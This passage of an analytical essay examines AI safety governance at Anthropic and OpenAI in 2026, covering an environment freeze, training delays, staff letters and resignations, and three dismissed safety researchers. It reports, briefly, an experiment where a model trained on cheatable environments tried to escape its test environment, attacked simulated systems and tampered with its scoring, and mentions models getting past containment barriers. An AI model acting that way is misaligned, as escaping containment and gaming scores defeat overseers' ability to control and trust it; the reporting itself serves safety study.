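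In April Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month. The teams responsible for quality and monitoring rebuilt the underlying software, while the engineers who owned the environments tested and repaired them. Someone other than those engineers had to recertify each repaired environment before it could be used in training. Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. The public record does not show who first suggested the freeze.

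A weakness of the new process was that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Google's engineers had the same problem with warnings about code, and Google responded by switching off checks that developers found unhelpful. Anthropic instead made warnings harder to dismiss and asked the engineers who own the environments to help make the monitors more accurate.

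Anthropic also tested the effects of such faults by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments in which models had been able to cheat. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved as badly.

The experiment shows that flawed environments can produce dangerous behaviour, which supports checking them. It can't show how much harm the freeze prevented, because the model was trained on a high concentration of bad tasks, whereas ordinary training mixes them with thousands of sound ones. Anthropic says only that the work may have prevented worse incidents and that gaps in it may have contributed to those that occurred.

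After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments. Before restarting the tests, it added automatic monitoring that can stop a run and alert a person. It also asked outside evaluators to confirm before each test that the environment was properly closed, and to check that the task could be solved, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. Most of the work had resumed by the end of August, although some high-risk environments still needed manual review.

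### From a staff letter to a delayed training run

Some of the pressure for slower development came from the people developing AI. In July 2026, the letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for greater coordination over the speed of AI progress. Anthropic says that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders signed it. The signatories had no power to enforce the request, and no company could have granted it alone because it required governments and competitors to take part.

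In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned publicly about the dangers of AI. Deutscher (2026) reported the reaction in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*. A few days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He also committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with much the same access as employees.

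The order of events suggests that staff influenced Amodei. But he gave the accelerating pace of AI since the summer as one of his reasons, and he may have been drafting the essay before Coxon resigned. Senior leaders had also signed the July letter, so the result was neither clearly bottom-up nor clearly top-down. By November, Anthropic had begun acting on the commitment by working with embedded evaluators.

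On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next frontier model from November to January. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety work, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Dozens of technical staff had already moved, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had raised the standard it wanted to meet before training. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

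The company's leaders could order all of this, and the public record does not show who proposed it. It is too early to tell whether the transfers will last. The delay came nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A company can evidently slow down without having promised to, but outsiders then have no rule to check its decision against.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical Tech Trenches newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic had listed its shares 11 days earlier, so it had an interest in looking responsible. But it had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the prospectus is better evidence than the essay. The newsletter accepts that some delay probably happened.

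The same critic objects to another new rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. An engineer who uses the new model to detect faulty training tasks faster is making models safer and probably more capable too, so the exemption could cover a lot of work.

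### Why companies listen to their staff

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how engineers can influence companies they don't work for. Many recruits tell Anthropic they chose it because of some safety practice. He asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and claims that once a few have, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, similarly argues that staff can influence their employers by objecting or resigning, because companies fear losing the people they need.

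Both men want this to be true, and neither provides figures. The mechanism is plausible while a few companies compete for scarce researchers. It would encourage practices that researchers know about and care about more than it would encourage careful review of access permissions, which rarely affects whether someone takes a job.

Staff have the most power when they act together. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, and he soon returned. Safety researchers had less success over the following months. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control highly capable AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and said it had been struggling to get computing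 power. OpenAI then closed the team, less than a year after making the promise, and spread its work among other groups.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI at the start of October 2026 and gave his reasons in an essay in The Atlantic, criticising a system he had helped to build. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current frontier safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length in his newsletter, thezvi.

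Robinson called his former colleagues intelligent and hard-working, but thought OpenAI moved from launch to launch without enough care. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", but thought this was no longer good enough for such capable models. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted AI companies to hire such people and adopt their methods, including several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one mistake could not cause a disaster.

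Robinson and Karnofsky disagree less than they seem to. Karnofsky argued that AI differs too much from nuclear power for nuclear methods to transfer quickly, but he was discussing how to estimate risks, while Robinson was mainly discussing how to run an organisation. A company can add a second barrier without knowing the probability that the first will fail. Anthropic concluded that its tests needed more than one barrier only after its models had got past the only one in place.

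An airline safety expert would know how crews come to ignore a checklist but might not recognise a faulty training environment, so experts from other industries would need to design any new process with the engineers. Robinson also accepts that good management cannot solve every problem, and he regards alignment as unsolved science. He wants companies to understand how to make models choose safely when unobserved before they build much more capable ones.

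Constantin reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied to the criticism by saying the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address containment more directly than they address the shortage of experienced safety engineers. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, said in a personal response that the core of the criticism was substantial and correct.

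Others disputed what the company's trial and error had achieved. Miles Brundage, who once worked on policy at OpenAI, regretted helping to spread the term "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing models and learning from their use, because it had become an excuse for releasing products with known flaws. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" replied that the practice had succeeded. He argued that if companies had now learned that going further was too dangerous, they had learned it this way, though this defence holds only while the failures are small enough to recover from.

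### Three dismissed researchers

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They had argued inside the company for preserving the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning, which is one of the better ways to detect misbehavior. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

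According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his work. The company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his safety concerns. Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking anything. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies on 8 October. They feared that the dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking up and that the company might withdraw from its work with METR.

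OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI said it was also completing contracts with outside safety assessors, and it agreed with the researchers that keeping models open to monitoring required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

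According to later Wall Street Journal reporting, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages. The inquiry reportedly began after a September article about a model whose reasoning was harder for people to see. The researchers deny breaking any rules and say they were encouraging openness across the field.

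Wiblin thought the first explanations were weak and probably a pretext, because they differed from person to person even though OpenAI had called all three researchers to meetings at the same time. The leak inquiry could also explain the timing, but it doesn't establish what the researchers sent or whether the policy forbade it. Outsiders haven't seen the messages or the investigation's findings, so they can't settle the dispute.

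The dismissals could affect safety work whichever account is right. Outside assessors depend on staff to tell them where to look, and an employee who is unsure which conversations are allowed will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing what its staff may share with assessors. The three had wanted more openness but had no power to require it. They obtained a statement of agreement about monitoring, and OpenAI's leaders can choose whether to act on it.

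### How resignations and incidents bias the record

| Change | Who proposed it | Who could compel it | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | METR's predecessor originated the approach | Anthropic's board | Dropped in February 2026 |
| OpenAI's rule that testers' concerns can block a launch, 2025 | Not public | OpenAI's leaders | Unclear, though tests for sycophancy continued |
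| Anthropic's security push, April 2026 | Its security team | Anthropic's leaders | Temporary, and mostly finished by early summer |
| Anthropic's freeze and new certification of training environments, April 2026 | Not public | Anthropic's leaders | The freeze ended after a month, and checks continued |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | Not public | OpenAI's leaders | The first ended in August |
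| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, September 2026 | Amodei, in public | Anthropic's leaders | At work by November |
| Anthropic's training delay and staff transfers, November 2026 | Not public | Anthropic's leaders | Too early to tell |

The proposer is unknown in four of these seven cases. The public record does not show product engineers designing a check for their own work in any of the seven, although this may well happen regularly without being announced. Companies announce executives' decisions and journalists report conflicts, so neither is likely to write about a research engineer adding a useful test.

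Resignations skew the remaining evidence toward rejected objections. An employee whose objection succeeded usually stays and has no reason to publish it. In a hypothetical example, 40 people at a company object to a launch in one year, and managers accept 30 of the objections and reject 10. The public hears about one accepted objection and five rejected ones, because some of the employees whose objections were rejected resign. Managers then appear to accept about 17% of objections, when they actually accept 75%.

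Staff silence can also hide a worse safety culture. Suppose managers at another company reject 30 of 40 objections, but staff would lose valuable shares or break a confidentiality agreement if they spoke, so the public might hear of none of the objections. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up shares to be free to criticise it. Not everyone can afford to do that. Counting public resignations is therefore a poor way to compare two companies' safety cultures.

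Incidents distort what companies disclose. Anthropic described the history of its April freeze and security push in a post explaining the July failures. Without those failures, it might never have published much of that detail. Anthropic also had to reassure readers, so the post is a better source for what the company did than for how well those measures worked.

Companies also find only the incidents they look for, so a developer that never looks has nothing to report. Anthropic might never have gone back through its records without OpenAI's disclosure.
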